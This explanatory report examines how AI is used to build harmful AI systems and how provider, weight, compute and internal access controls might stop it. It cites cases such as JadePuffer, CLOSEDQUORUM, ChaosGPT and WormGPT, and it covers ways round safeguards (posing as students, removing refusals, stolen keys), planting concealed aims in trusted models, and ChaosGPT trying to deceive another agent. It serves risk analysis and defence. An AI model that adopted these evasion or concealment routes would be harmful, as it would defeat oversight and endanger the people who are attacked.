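# Using AI to build harmful AI systems, and how far access controls can prevent it

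## What it means to build a harmful AI system with AI

Several companies offer AI models that write working computer code on request. People use these models to build websites, accounting programs and other AI systems. Much of this work is useful, but a person with the same access can ask a model to help make a system that steals or sabotages, and a person with no bad intentions can make a dangerous one through haste. Someone therefore has to decide who may use a capable code-writing model, and on what terms. That could be the model's provider (the company that runs the model and lets others use it), a cloud company that rents out computers, or a government.

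Whoever sets access controls needs to know what counts as building a harmful AI system, because a rule that covers the wrong activity will block ordinary programmers or miss the people it is meant to stop.

### How a model becomes a system

A model is a long list of learned numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools and software that let it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

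Developers first pretrain the model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it. An algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. They give it examples of good answers, or they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't.

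The last step is integration. Someone writes instructions that give the model a role and a goal, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and adds software, called scaffolding, that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next one. An AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction is called an agent.

These stages differ enormously in cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out nearly everyone. Writing instructions and connecting tools takes only ordinary programming. So a builder (the person or group that creates or alters an AI system) will usually start with a model that somebody else has trained and give it an aim at the end of the process.

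A code-writing model can help build a harmful AI system by writing the scaffolding or preparing data for fine-tuning. The finished system also runs on a model, which may be a different one, so a provider that refuses to help with construction may still find its model running inside the product. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call on, points out that once coding agents build tools for other agents, the number of human developers no longer limits the supply of tools. The study lists this among structural risks that remain mostly theoretical.

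### Direct harm, ordinary malware and harmful systems

A harmful objective is an aim, given to an AI system or learned by it, that leads to damage to people or property when the system pursues it, whether or not the builder intended that. Most criminal use of AI so far falls outside this definition because it involves no AI system that pursues an aim.

Some people use a model to do harm directly. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a survey by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a suspected China-linked actor who used Gemini models to research phishing techniques and get technical help at several stages of an intrusion. The actor set the goal and carried out each step, while the model answered questions.

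Others use a model to write ordinary malware. An Iranian state-sponsored group in the same survey used Gemini while developing its own malicious programs, including a server for sending commands to infected machines. A program of that sort contains no model. It follows the instructions that its author settled in advance, and the AI's part ends when the code is finished. (Criminal chatbots, which sellers advertise on underground forums, mostly serve these two uses.)

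Building a harmful AI system goes further, because the product itself chooses what to do next. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of such a product, an agent for running cyberattacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), its operators had given it about 74 tools and allowed it up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its tasks ranged from finding targets and stealing passwords to reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. The researchers captured the instructions with a decoy that did not execute the attackers' tools, so the capture is good evidence of how the operators designed the agent but little evidence of how well it works. None of the individual techniques was new, but the researchers found the combination significant because an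 operator could give the model a goal and leave it to work.

Malicious programs that call a language model while they run are harder to classify. In 2025, the Russian government-backed group APT28 used one, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program asks a model for commands that will collect information about the computer and copy documents from it, runs whatever comes back, and sends the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as the first case in which it saw malware query a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL is an AI system on a literal reading, since it acts on a model's output, but it is better understood as ordinary malware with one part generated while it runs. Its author decided in advance what it would collect, and the model wrote the commands without determining what happened next.

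CLOSEDQUORUM is closer to the boundary of what counts as a harmful AI system. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, disclosed this Windows program in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), the program has four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) vote on a fixed menu of actions: steal data, inject code into other programs, or secure a lasting foothold on the machine. It then carries out the winning action without further orders from a human operator.

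CLOSEDQUORUM counts as an AI system with a harmful objective under the test of who chooses the next step, because AI models make that choice. It is a very limited one, since its builder set the objective and wrote the only three actions the models can choose from. It is unknown whether it has harmed anyone. The copy Talos examined had placeholders instead of access keys for the models, and the researchers never saw it run against a live target.

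The classification matters in practice because ordinary malware, once written, no longer needs the provider whose model helped to write it, while CLOSEDQUORUM needs its four providers for as long as it runs. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that it can be slowed or stopped if a model refuses, or if a provider limits the rate of requests or closes the account. The operators of the agent that Symantec found avoided both account bans and the bill by running their work through other people's exposed AI services and stolen keys.

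### The builder's intention

Harmful systems also differ in whether the builder was malicious and intended the harm, or was careless and skipped precautions that would have prevented it. Pistono and Yampolskiy's 2016 paper on malevolent AI gives examples of carelessness: connecting an untested system to the internet, setting goals that nobody has checked for side effects, or putting a system in charge of power plants or financial markets. The harm also depends on which tools a system has. *How are AI agents used?* traces several incidents with erring agents to their access to tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails and modifying databases.

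A well-built system can also become harmful through no fault of its builder, if its hardware fails or an intruder takes it over. A system may learn a harmful aim by accident in training, even if its builder is careful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar division, attributing a possible loss of human control over AI to technical failures, corner cutting or intentional malicious use.

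The three cases call for different remedies. Identity checks may keep out a known criminal, but they do nothing about a careless engineer with a real name, a real employer and an honest purpose. Where the builder is blameless, the controls need to restrict who can alter or command the system afterwards, rather than who may build it. Choosing a remedy is difficult because a provider cannot observe intention and has to infer it from the requests it receives.

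### Where the idea comes from

People worried about deliberately harmful AI before the current models existed. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and timing. The table gives one of his examples for each combination.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
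|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A saboteur with access alters the software | Designers set goals that conflict with human values | A complete system arrives from an unknown source | A self-improving system acquires goals of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the sign of the system's goal | A user issues a badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system behaves well for years, then tries to take over |

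Some of these were far-fetched in 2015 and still are, such as the idea that the unknown source might be a signal from extraterrestrials. The reversed sign has proved more realistic. Yampolskiy imagined an attacker changing a system for curing cancer so that it maximises cancer cases. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how researchers in 2022 changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were designs on a computer, and making a weapon would still require a chemist and a laboratory.

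Yampolskiy's main claim was that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a deliberate design can include every other type of unsafe component. Critics of AI safety research had argued that the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. Yampolskiy added that this argument does not apply when someone intends to make a dangerous system.

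The argument only partly supports the ranking. A malicious builder can copy any flaw that a careless one introduces by accident, so the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one. But the argument doesn't establish how many people will try or how many of them will be competent. The claim about defence is stronger, because a malicious builder will resist repairs that a careless one would usually welcome. Yampolskiy thought that little could be done to prevent malevolent AI once AI was widespread, and very little until deliberately creating it was a crime. But he did not discuss companies that keep a model on their own computers and can refuse customers, and much of today's access control depends on such companies.

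*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and review of published classifications of AI risk, later used this taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes, partly because the taxonomy was simple and often cited.

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, then treated deliberate malice as a separate subject. They wrote that nobody had yet published on how to design a malevolent machine, although security researchers routinely publish attacks so that others can prepare defences. They withheld any design details that would help an attacker and that defenders could not quickly counter. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article for The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared the work to medical research on how diseases arise and spread.

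The paper's list of possible builders is still useful. It includes criminals, militaries and doomsday cults, as expected, but also corporations seeking a monopoly, people who ignore caution to prove that AI is safe, and safety researchers who create a problem to justify their funding. Several of these would pass a background check. In the paper's account, a very capable system can be harmful without being hostile to people if it is indifferent to what they need. Much of the rest is speculation about a superintelligence that manipulates markets and governments, and the paper reports no experiments.

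The two authors saw no clear solution to whether AI code should be secret or open, a question that matters for access. They held that secret, proprietary software gives a malicious project ideal cover, but conceded that openly published AI code could let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one.

Both papers predicted that AI would become a finished product to which the owner would "just add goals". In April 2023 an anonymous user did this with Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that turned a language model into an agent and was intended for developing business ideas. The user gave it a different character and a different list of goals, including "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality", and posted a video of the result under the name ChaosGPT. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT ran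 on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service and could browse the web, save files, execute code and talk to other agents.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the AI, ChaosGPT, searched the web for the most destructive weapon and found the Soviet Tsar Bomba. It started a second agent to research weapons, but that agent declined, and ChaosGPT tried and failed to deceive it into helping. Its only effect on the world was two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to do worse.

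ChaosGPT is almost worthless as evidence of danger in 2023, and the user may have meant it as a joke. But it shows how little separates a harmless agent from one with a harmful objective, since the two used the same scaffolding and differed only in a few lines of description and goals. Neither Vice nor The Decoder mentions any intervention by OpenAI. ChaosGPT failed because its model was weak, and a more capable model removes that protection.

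### Three questions and four places

Access control means deciding who may use a capable model, what they may use it for, and who checks. These are separate questions, since a company can verify a customer's identity without learning anything about the project. Purpose is hard to judge because the same request can be innocent or harmful. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who posed as students or as players in security competitions, and notes that the requests would have been benign from a real player. On checking, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that judging how far agents assist malicious use requires information on how people use them, and that authorities need some way to identify the user after an attack.

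Somebody can ask a builder these questions at four places, the most familiar of which is the provider's service. When a company keeps the weights to itself and customers use the model over the internet, every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can refuse the request, record it or close the account.

Developers can also control access to a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without going through a provider. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, decides on access only once, at release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models, and that users can more easily remove their safeguards (the measures meant to stop harmful use). For closed models, controlling access to the weights means preventing theft.

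Computing power is a third place to apply access controls, since some developers rent their chips from specialised companies that can ask customers what they intend to do with them. These checks work best for pretraining, because it needs so many chips. They work poorly for fine-tuning and scaffolding, where most builders of harmful systems would start. Distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities) and methods that spread training over many sites have further reduced the dependence on large central facilities.

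Finally, the developer's own employees may work with models that no customer has seen. Rules for customers do not apply to these employees. Outsiders know little about how companies use AI systems internally, so the developer has to do most of the checking.

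## Listing what could be built, by whom and at what cost

Someone can build a harmful AI system in four ways: by giving an existing model harmful instructions and tools, altering an open-weight model, training a new model from scratch, or planting a harmful aim in a system that other people will trust. Some builders will combine these methods, for example by altering an open-weight model and then connecting it to tools. The methods differ most in what the builder must obtain first, which largely determines who can use each one and who could stop them.

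### Giving an existing model harmful instructions and tools

Building on an existing model is the cheapest route. The builder can open an account with a provider, steal the key to somebody else's account or download an open-weight model. The builder then needs scaffolding, suitable tools and a server to run them on, but no training data. If a provider runs the model, the builder also needs almost no computing power. Anyone who runs a large open-weight model has to rent or buy chips with enough memory to hold it.

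A code-writing model can do most of the construction, because scaffolding is ordinary software. It can write, test and repair the connection to each tool. It is less help in getting a server that the police can't trace to the builder, or a way to collect a ransom.

The builder also needs less skill than a few years ago. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces the history of agents for penetration testing, the legitimate business of breaking into clients' computers to find weaknesses. The models of early 2023 were mostly poor at it, but by 2025, prototypes could match junior human testers. Existing tools improved sharply when a new generation of models appeared around November 2025, and the success rate of one tool, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25. Happe and Cito built cochise, and its success rate must have started at about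 6% or less to rise 16-fold, so the figure partly reflects how weak the tool had been. Still, a builder with mediocre scaffolding can get a much better agent by switching to a newer model.

Anyone from a lone individual to a state could therefore take this route. A company insider could too, and would have access to models that the public can't use.

### JadePuffer

The best-described criminal case on this route is JadePuffer, an attacker that the cloud security company Sysdig observed and named in 2026. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, assessed it in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) as the first documented case of ransomware (an attack that locks a victim's data and demands payment) that a language model ran from end to end.

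The agent got into a machine through a flaw in Langflow, a free framework for building AI applications. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, but the machine's owner had not installed the fix. The agent searched the machine for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to cloud and AI services, then looked for other computers it could reach. Its real target was a separate server that held databases and the settings for a company's online services. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding Bitcoin. It then deleted whole databases.

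The extortion attempt was botched. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a stock example from developers' documentation, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator had supplied it.

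Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or configuration. Clark inferred that a language model was directing the attack from more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker ran. The code was full of commentary explaining why each step was worth taking, which people rarely write in code they will use once. After one failed login, the attacker sent a 15-line correction for that specific fault in 31 seconds. In sessions weeks apart, it acted on text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

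Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Speed alone proves little. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, reports that a human attacker went from exploiting a flaw in another program to reaching a network's gateway server in eight seconds. The commentary suggests that a model wrote the code, but a person could have copied it from a chatbot. A person would find it much harder to prepare a repair for a fault nobody foresaw, so the content of the corrections is stronger evidence than their timing. The response to the planted text may be stronger still, although Clark does not disclose what the text was.

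The case for a model-driven attack is fairly strong, but it comes from one company, Sysdig, which sells products that detect such attacks. When The Decoder covered the report, no victim, police force or other security firm had confirmed it.

Even by Sysdig's account, the model did not run everything. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* quotes Clark's later clarification that a human "still set up and pointed the operation" and provided the servers behind it. The database password, whose origin Clark had first described as unknown, came from an earlier break-in. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), from another security company, Expel, described the operator as distinctly unskilled, partly because nobody had kept the decryption key. If that is right, an unskilled person directed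 an agent that could destroy a company's databases, but failed at the extortion.

JadePuffer's agent fits the definition of a harmful AI system. It combined a model with tools, chose its own next steps, and had the objective of damaging property for gain. Somebody must have built it by setting it up with that objective. It is not known whether a code-writing model helped them, or which model the agent used. Financial Express reports that researchers at Microsoft suspect a stripped-down open-weight model rather than a leading commercial one. If so, no provider could have stopped the agent by closing an account.

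The same operator returned later in July. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agent broke into the same Langflow machine and, on its second attempt, deployed new ransomware called ENCFORGE. It targets about 180 file types, including trained models and their training data. Sysdig puts the cost of rebuilding and retraining a lost model at $75,000 to $500,000. ENCFORGE appears from the description to be ordinary malware, so cutting off the agent's access to its model would not disable copies already in place.

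In the same month as the JadePuffer case, somebody used an open-source agent framework to attack Thailand's finance ministry, according to press coverage cited by Happe and colleagues. They argue that requiring a human to approve an agent's actions protects only against accidents, since a criminal can approve the attack.

### Altering an open-weight model

A builder who finds that a model refuses too much, or knows too little about the task, can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. This takes a set of examples, some computing power and a working knowledge of machine learning. A code-writing model can prepare the examples, write the training program and diagnose it when it fails. Many builders can skip this work because other people have already published versions with the refusals removed.

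The standard estimate of the computation needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

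Suppose a builder fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for a 2023 data-centre chip, would finish in 10,500 seconds, or about three hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, this would cost about $9.

The actual cost would be somewhat higher. A model of this size takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a common chip of that generation has 80 gigabytes of memory. The builder would therefore have to use several chips or train only a small set of added weights. Failed attempts would add to the cost, and preparing the examples may take longer than the training. Even if all this multiplied the cost by a hundred, the total would be $900, which one person could afford.

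However, cheap fine-tuning on a small set of examples adds little general ability. It can make a model more willing to help with something, or better at a narrow task, but the result is about as capable overall as the open-weight model the builder started with. That used to be a serious handicap for anyone building an attack agent. Happe and colleagues note that until recently autonomous penetration testing required frontier models available only through a provider, whereas newer research suggests that small models running on the builder's own machine can compete.

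Criminal chatbots are the documented products of this route, although it's often unclear whether their makers altered a model. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined WormGPT, the best-known brand, and a free rival.

The original WormGPT appeared in July 2023. Its creator reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and claimed to have fine-tuned it on confidential data about malware. By the formula above, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of such data would have taken one chip 15 minutes. Subscriptions cost from tens to hundreds of euros a month. The creator closed the service that summer, blaming the publicity.

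Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. Around the end of September 2025, the makers of WormGPT 4 began advertising it for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and they also offered the full source code. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. In Unit 42's tests, it wrote a working script to encrypt a computer's PDF files and a ransom note with a price that doubled after 72 hours. It also writes fluent messages that imitate a chief executive or a supplier.

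KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 first identified in July 2025, is free and took the researchers less than five minutes to install on most Linux systems. It wrote a phishing email from an imaginary bank, as well as basic scripts for moving between computers and stealing email. Its makers claimed more than 500 registered users.

Unit 42's tests show that the chatbots write convincing messages and simple code, which the researchers call rudimentary in places. The researchers did not test whether a novice could use these to break into a defended network, so the tests do not fully support Unit 42's conclusion that such tools let novices launch operations that once needed expertise.

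If its creator told the truth, making the original WormGPT counts as building an AI system, since it involved changing a model's weights and turning the result into a service. But unlike JadePuffer's agent, the chatbot had no harmful objective of its own. It answered questions, and its customers decided what to do with the answers.

WormGPT 4's underlying model is harder to identify because its makers won't say whether they trained or fine-tuned one or only found wording that gets around the safeguards of someone else's. KawaiiGPT's makers say theirs is custom-built, but Unit 42 neither confirms nor rejects this. The difference may not matter to buyers, but it affects how a product can be shut down. If the product passes customers' requests to a commercial model, that model's provider can detect the traffic and cut it off, whereas shutting down a product that runs on open weights requires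 finding the people or servers behind it.

### Training a new model from scratch

Training a frontier model is a different kind of undertaking. For a run of 10^26 operations, a size that some laws use as a threshold, 100,000 of the same chips would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Training a model with 10^26 operations would take nearly 70 million chip-hours. At the assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $210 million, in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars. Most people would find the data just as hard to obtain, since a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens for that many operations.

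A code-writing model can help clean the data and can help with almost all of the programming, including the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. It can't supply the chips or the electricity, which is on the order of 100 megawatts for a cluster of this size. States and the largest technology companies can plausibly take this route in full. An insider could take it only by gaining control of a cluster that their employer already runs.

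Smaller models are much cheaper to train. Training one with 6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, which 100 chips could finish in four days for around $30,000. A criminal group could pay that, but it would have little reason to because it can download a better model for free. The exception is a specialised model for a narrow scientific task, which may need little computing power and may have no good downloadable substitute. The drug-design system that researchers applied to chemical weapons in 2022 was one such model.

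The frontier run takes about 24 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning run, so controls on computing power are much more practical for the frontier run. Few companies can supply 100,000 chips for a month, and a government could require them to find out who the customer is and what the chips are for. The building that houses the chips would also be hard to hide. A rule that covered the fine-tuning run would have to apply to everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon, including students and small firms, and a builder could still avoid it by buying a few chips.

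A cloud company may refuse a customer it has reason to suspect, but it can't expect to notice three hours of harmful fine-tuning among many harmless jobs that look the same. Giving a model instructions and tools requires no training run, so a limit on training would not apply, leaving only the provider's own controls.

### Planting a harmful aim in a trusted system

The remaining route is open to someone in a position to change a system that other people will install or obey. They make that system harmful instead of building one to attack people with. They could add examples to its training data, alter its weights or code, or edit the instructions it runs on. The result might be a coding assistant that leaves weaknesses in certain programs, or a model with a hidden loyalty (a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group).

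The computing may cost no more than fine-tuning, and changing the instructions costs nothing. The builder needs permission to make the change, or a way around needing it, and enough skill to get the change past testing. The need to pass testing makes this route harder than it looks. Unlike an openly criminal chatbot, which only has to be useful to criminals, a planted aim has to stay hidden until it takes effect, in a system that honest colleagues keep testing and retraining.

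A code-writing model can explain an unfamiliar codebase, draft the change and generate training examples, but the plan also depends on trust that the model can't provide. Company insiders are the obvious candidates to carry it out because they already have that trust. A state could recruit an insider or break in. A lone individual could carry out the plan on a small scale by maintaining a free tool that many developers use.

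Criminals could also break into a company's systems to tamper with its models. Help Net Security reports that Clark, commenting on the JadePuffer operator's move to AI infrastructure, pointed out that Langflow machines sit close to model weights and training pipelines. An intruder with enough access to encrypt a company's models could often replace them with altered copies instead. A ransom demand would alert the company to an attack, but the company might use an altered model for months without noticing. Sysdig does not describe any such replacement in the JadePuffer case.

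### Has anyone come close to mass destruction?

No AI system built to cause mass destruction is publicly known to have come close to doing so. ChaosGPT got no further than posting two tweets. JadePuffer destroyed data, but its operator apparently wanted money. Criminal chatbots help with fraud and basic malware.

Specialists in terrorism also write about such an attack as something still to come. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern and makes nine predictions about how the first one may occur, but its scenarios are hypothetical. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the expected threats "remain hypothetical" and that terrorists have tended to choose technology that is cheap,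 accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, forecasts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

The point about cheap and reliable technology is a good reason not to expect a terrorist group to train its own frontier model, but it is less reassuring about the other routes. An agent is already cheap and easy to obtain. JadePuffer's agent most lacked reliability, which is likely to improve as the models do.

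A firmer obstacle is that killing large numbers of people usually requires more than software. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory with the minimal cost of starting to hack with an off-the-shelf model. An AI system might help a group plan laboratory work, but the group would still need the laboratory. This obstacle would matter less for an attack on power or water supplies, where an AI system can do physical damage through the computers that control them.

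Governments keep their own weapons programmes secret and may not disclose the plots they foil, so the lack of a publicly known case is better evidence about individuals and criminal groups than about states.

The table sets the four routes against what each requires, who could take it and where somebody might intervene.

| Route | What the builder needs | Who could plausibly take it | Possible control points |
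|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an existing model harmful instructions and tools | An account, a stolen key or a downloaded model; scaffolding, tools and a server; basic programming skill | Lone individual, criminal group, company insider, state | The provider's identity checks, refusals, monitoring and account closures; protection of access keys. With an open-weight model, there is no provider to intervene |
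| Altering an open-weight model | The weights; a small set of examples; a few chips for some hours; some knowledge of machine learning | Lone individual, criminal group, company insider, state | The developer's decision to release the weights; to a lesser extent, websites that host altered models and companies that rent out chips |
| Training a new model from scratch | For a frontier model, trillions of tokens, about 100,000 chips for a month, hundreds of millions of dollars and an expert team | State or very large company; an insider who controls an employer's cluster; a criminal group only for small models | Chip sellers, cloud companies and governments |
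| Planting a harmful aim in a trusted system | The ability to change the data, code, weights or instructions; skill at concealment; little computing power | Company insider or state; a criminal group that breaks in; a lone individual who maintains a popular free tool | The developer's internal permissions, reviews and logs; security against intruders; customers' checks before they install a system |

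## Measuring how much AI help adds

When a provider refuses to help someone build a harmful system, that person may give up or switch to another model. If they switch, the refusal prevents harm only to the extent that the other model helps them less. The value of a restriction therefore depends on the restricted model's uplift (how much it raises a person's chance of success) over the best substitute they can still get, rather than over having no AI at all. The substitute will often be an open-weight model, but it could be a model from a less careful provider or a hired programmer.

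Talos, the Cisco team that disclosed CLOSEDQUORUM, studied the logs that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. When one model refused to help an attacker, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the work.

### A formula for harms prevented

A rough estimate of what a restriction achieves is:

harms prevented = attempts × share of attempters stopped × (success rate with the restricted model − success rate with the best unrestricted one)

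In a hypothetical example, 50 people try to build a harmful system in a year, and the restriction keeps 80% of them from using the restricted model. Attempts succeed 30% of the time with that model and 20% of the time with the best unrestricted one.

50 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 4

Without the restriction, 15 of the 50 would succeed. With it, 3 of the 10 people who still get access succeed, along with 8 of the 40 who have to use the substitute, which makes 11. Now suppose there is no substitute, and that people working unaided succeed 5% of the time:

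50 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 10

Anyone who measures uplift against no AI, when a substitute exists, will credit the restriction with preventing ten harms when it prevents four.

The formula treats all harms as equally bad and assumes that everyone who is turned away tries again. If 10 of the 40 gave up instead, the restriction in the first example would prevent two more harms. The formula also assumes that the people a restriction stops are as competent as those it misses, which is probably wrong.

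The success rates are the hardest part to estimate. The closest evidence comes from tests of how well models build and train other models for legitimate purposes.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can fine-tune a language model without help. Each agent gets a small base model, one data-centre chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a test. The seven tests include school arithmetic, medical advice and function calling (writing a correct command to a software tool). The agent can use the internet but gets no starter code or data, so it has to find examples and write the training program itself, then hand in a trained model. A separate model checks for cheating, such as training on the test's answers, and a run that cheated gets the untrained model's score.

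In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that had solved none of the short programming problems in an initial check. The agent's first training attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours, so it reduced the amount of data and started again. The finished model solved 37% of the problems. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and chip time cost at most about $30. The computing for fine-tuning was already cheap, and this run suggests that the skilled labour is becoming cheap too.

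In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2% across four base models and all seven tests. Scores have risen a good deal since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, compares newer agents with a framework the researchers built. The framework plans the training using a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time so the agent can identify which change helped.

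| Agent | Weights of the agent's model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base models) | | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | Open | 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | Open | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Closed | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Closed | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer framework | Open | 39.0 |
| None (official fine-tuned versions) | | 51.1 |

The last row is a loose human baseline. It gives the scores of the versions that the base models' developers fine-tuned and released. Those developers had expert teams and thousands of chip-hours, far more than the agent's ten. But they wanted an assistant that was good at everything, while the agent had to improve on one test at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official versions at function calling, by 94% to 85%, but fell far behind them at creative writing. The table doesn't show what a human engineer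 could do in the same ten hours.

The bottom of the scale is also misleading. Rank and colleagues found that the base models score 18.1% if the prompt contains a few worked examples, so part of the agents' gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the expected format.

For access controls, the gap between open and closed models matters more than the gap between models and the human baseline. A builder who lost access to GPT-5.6 Sol and switched to Kimi K3 would score about four points lower. One who switched to GLM-5.2 with better scaffolding would score no lower, if the TrainExplorer result holds up. TrainExplorer's developers ran that test themselves. The closed models in the table are no longer the newest, so the current gap may be wider.

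Fine-tuning can also improve a substitute. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, recorded other models doing this kind of work and fine-tuned an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters on 1,240 examples from the recordings. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 got in the same set-up. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 36.4%. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table, because Gao, Yu and colleagues used a weaker chip and gave the agents written guidance. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 26.2% in their set-up and 19.0% in the TrainExplorer team's comparison.

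### Larger building jobs

Fine-tuning a small model is a modest task. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, set agents six larger ones, which together cover most of what an AI developer does:

- pretraining a language model from scratch
- preparing a model so that it gains more from later training
- turning a model into a coding agent by rewarding it for completed tasks
- writing the software that runs a model with 320 billion parameters
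- writing the scaffolding for a coding agent
- managing 28 models on a cluster of chips

The agents had between 4 and 12 hours, up to 16 chips and no internet access. Zhou and colleagues compared their results with those of established human-built software and training recipes on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built version on all six tasks and scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, scored below all three proprietary models but was the cheapest agent to run, at $4.36.

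On these tasks, a builder who lost access to the best closed model would lose much more than on PostTrainBench. But few builders of harmful systems need to pretrain a model or manage a cluster. The scaffolding task is closest to what they do. Given six hours and only Python's standard library, Opus 5.5 wrote scaffolding that did at least as well as Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product, at fixing bugs and writing code for chips. Such help may add little to a criminal's chances, though, because good scaffolding that others have built is already free to download.

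Zhou and colleagues go well beyond their results when they suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to take over AI development altogether. The human-built systems are general-purpose, while the agent could tune its own for a single job. Each job also had a fixed goal and a number to improve, and much of AI research has neither.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The two companies have also published measurements of their own work. All the figures here are self-reported.

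Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

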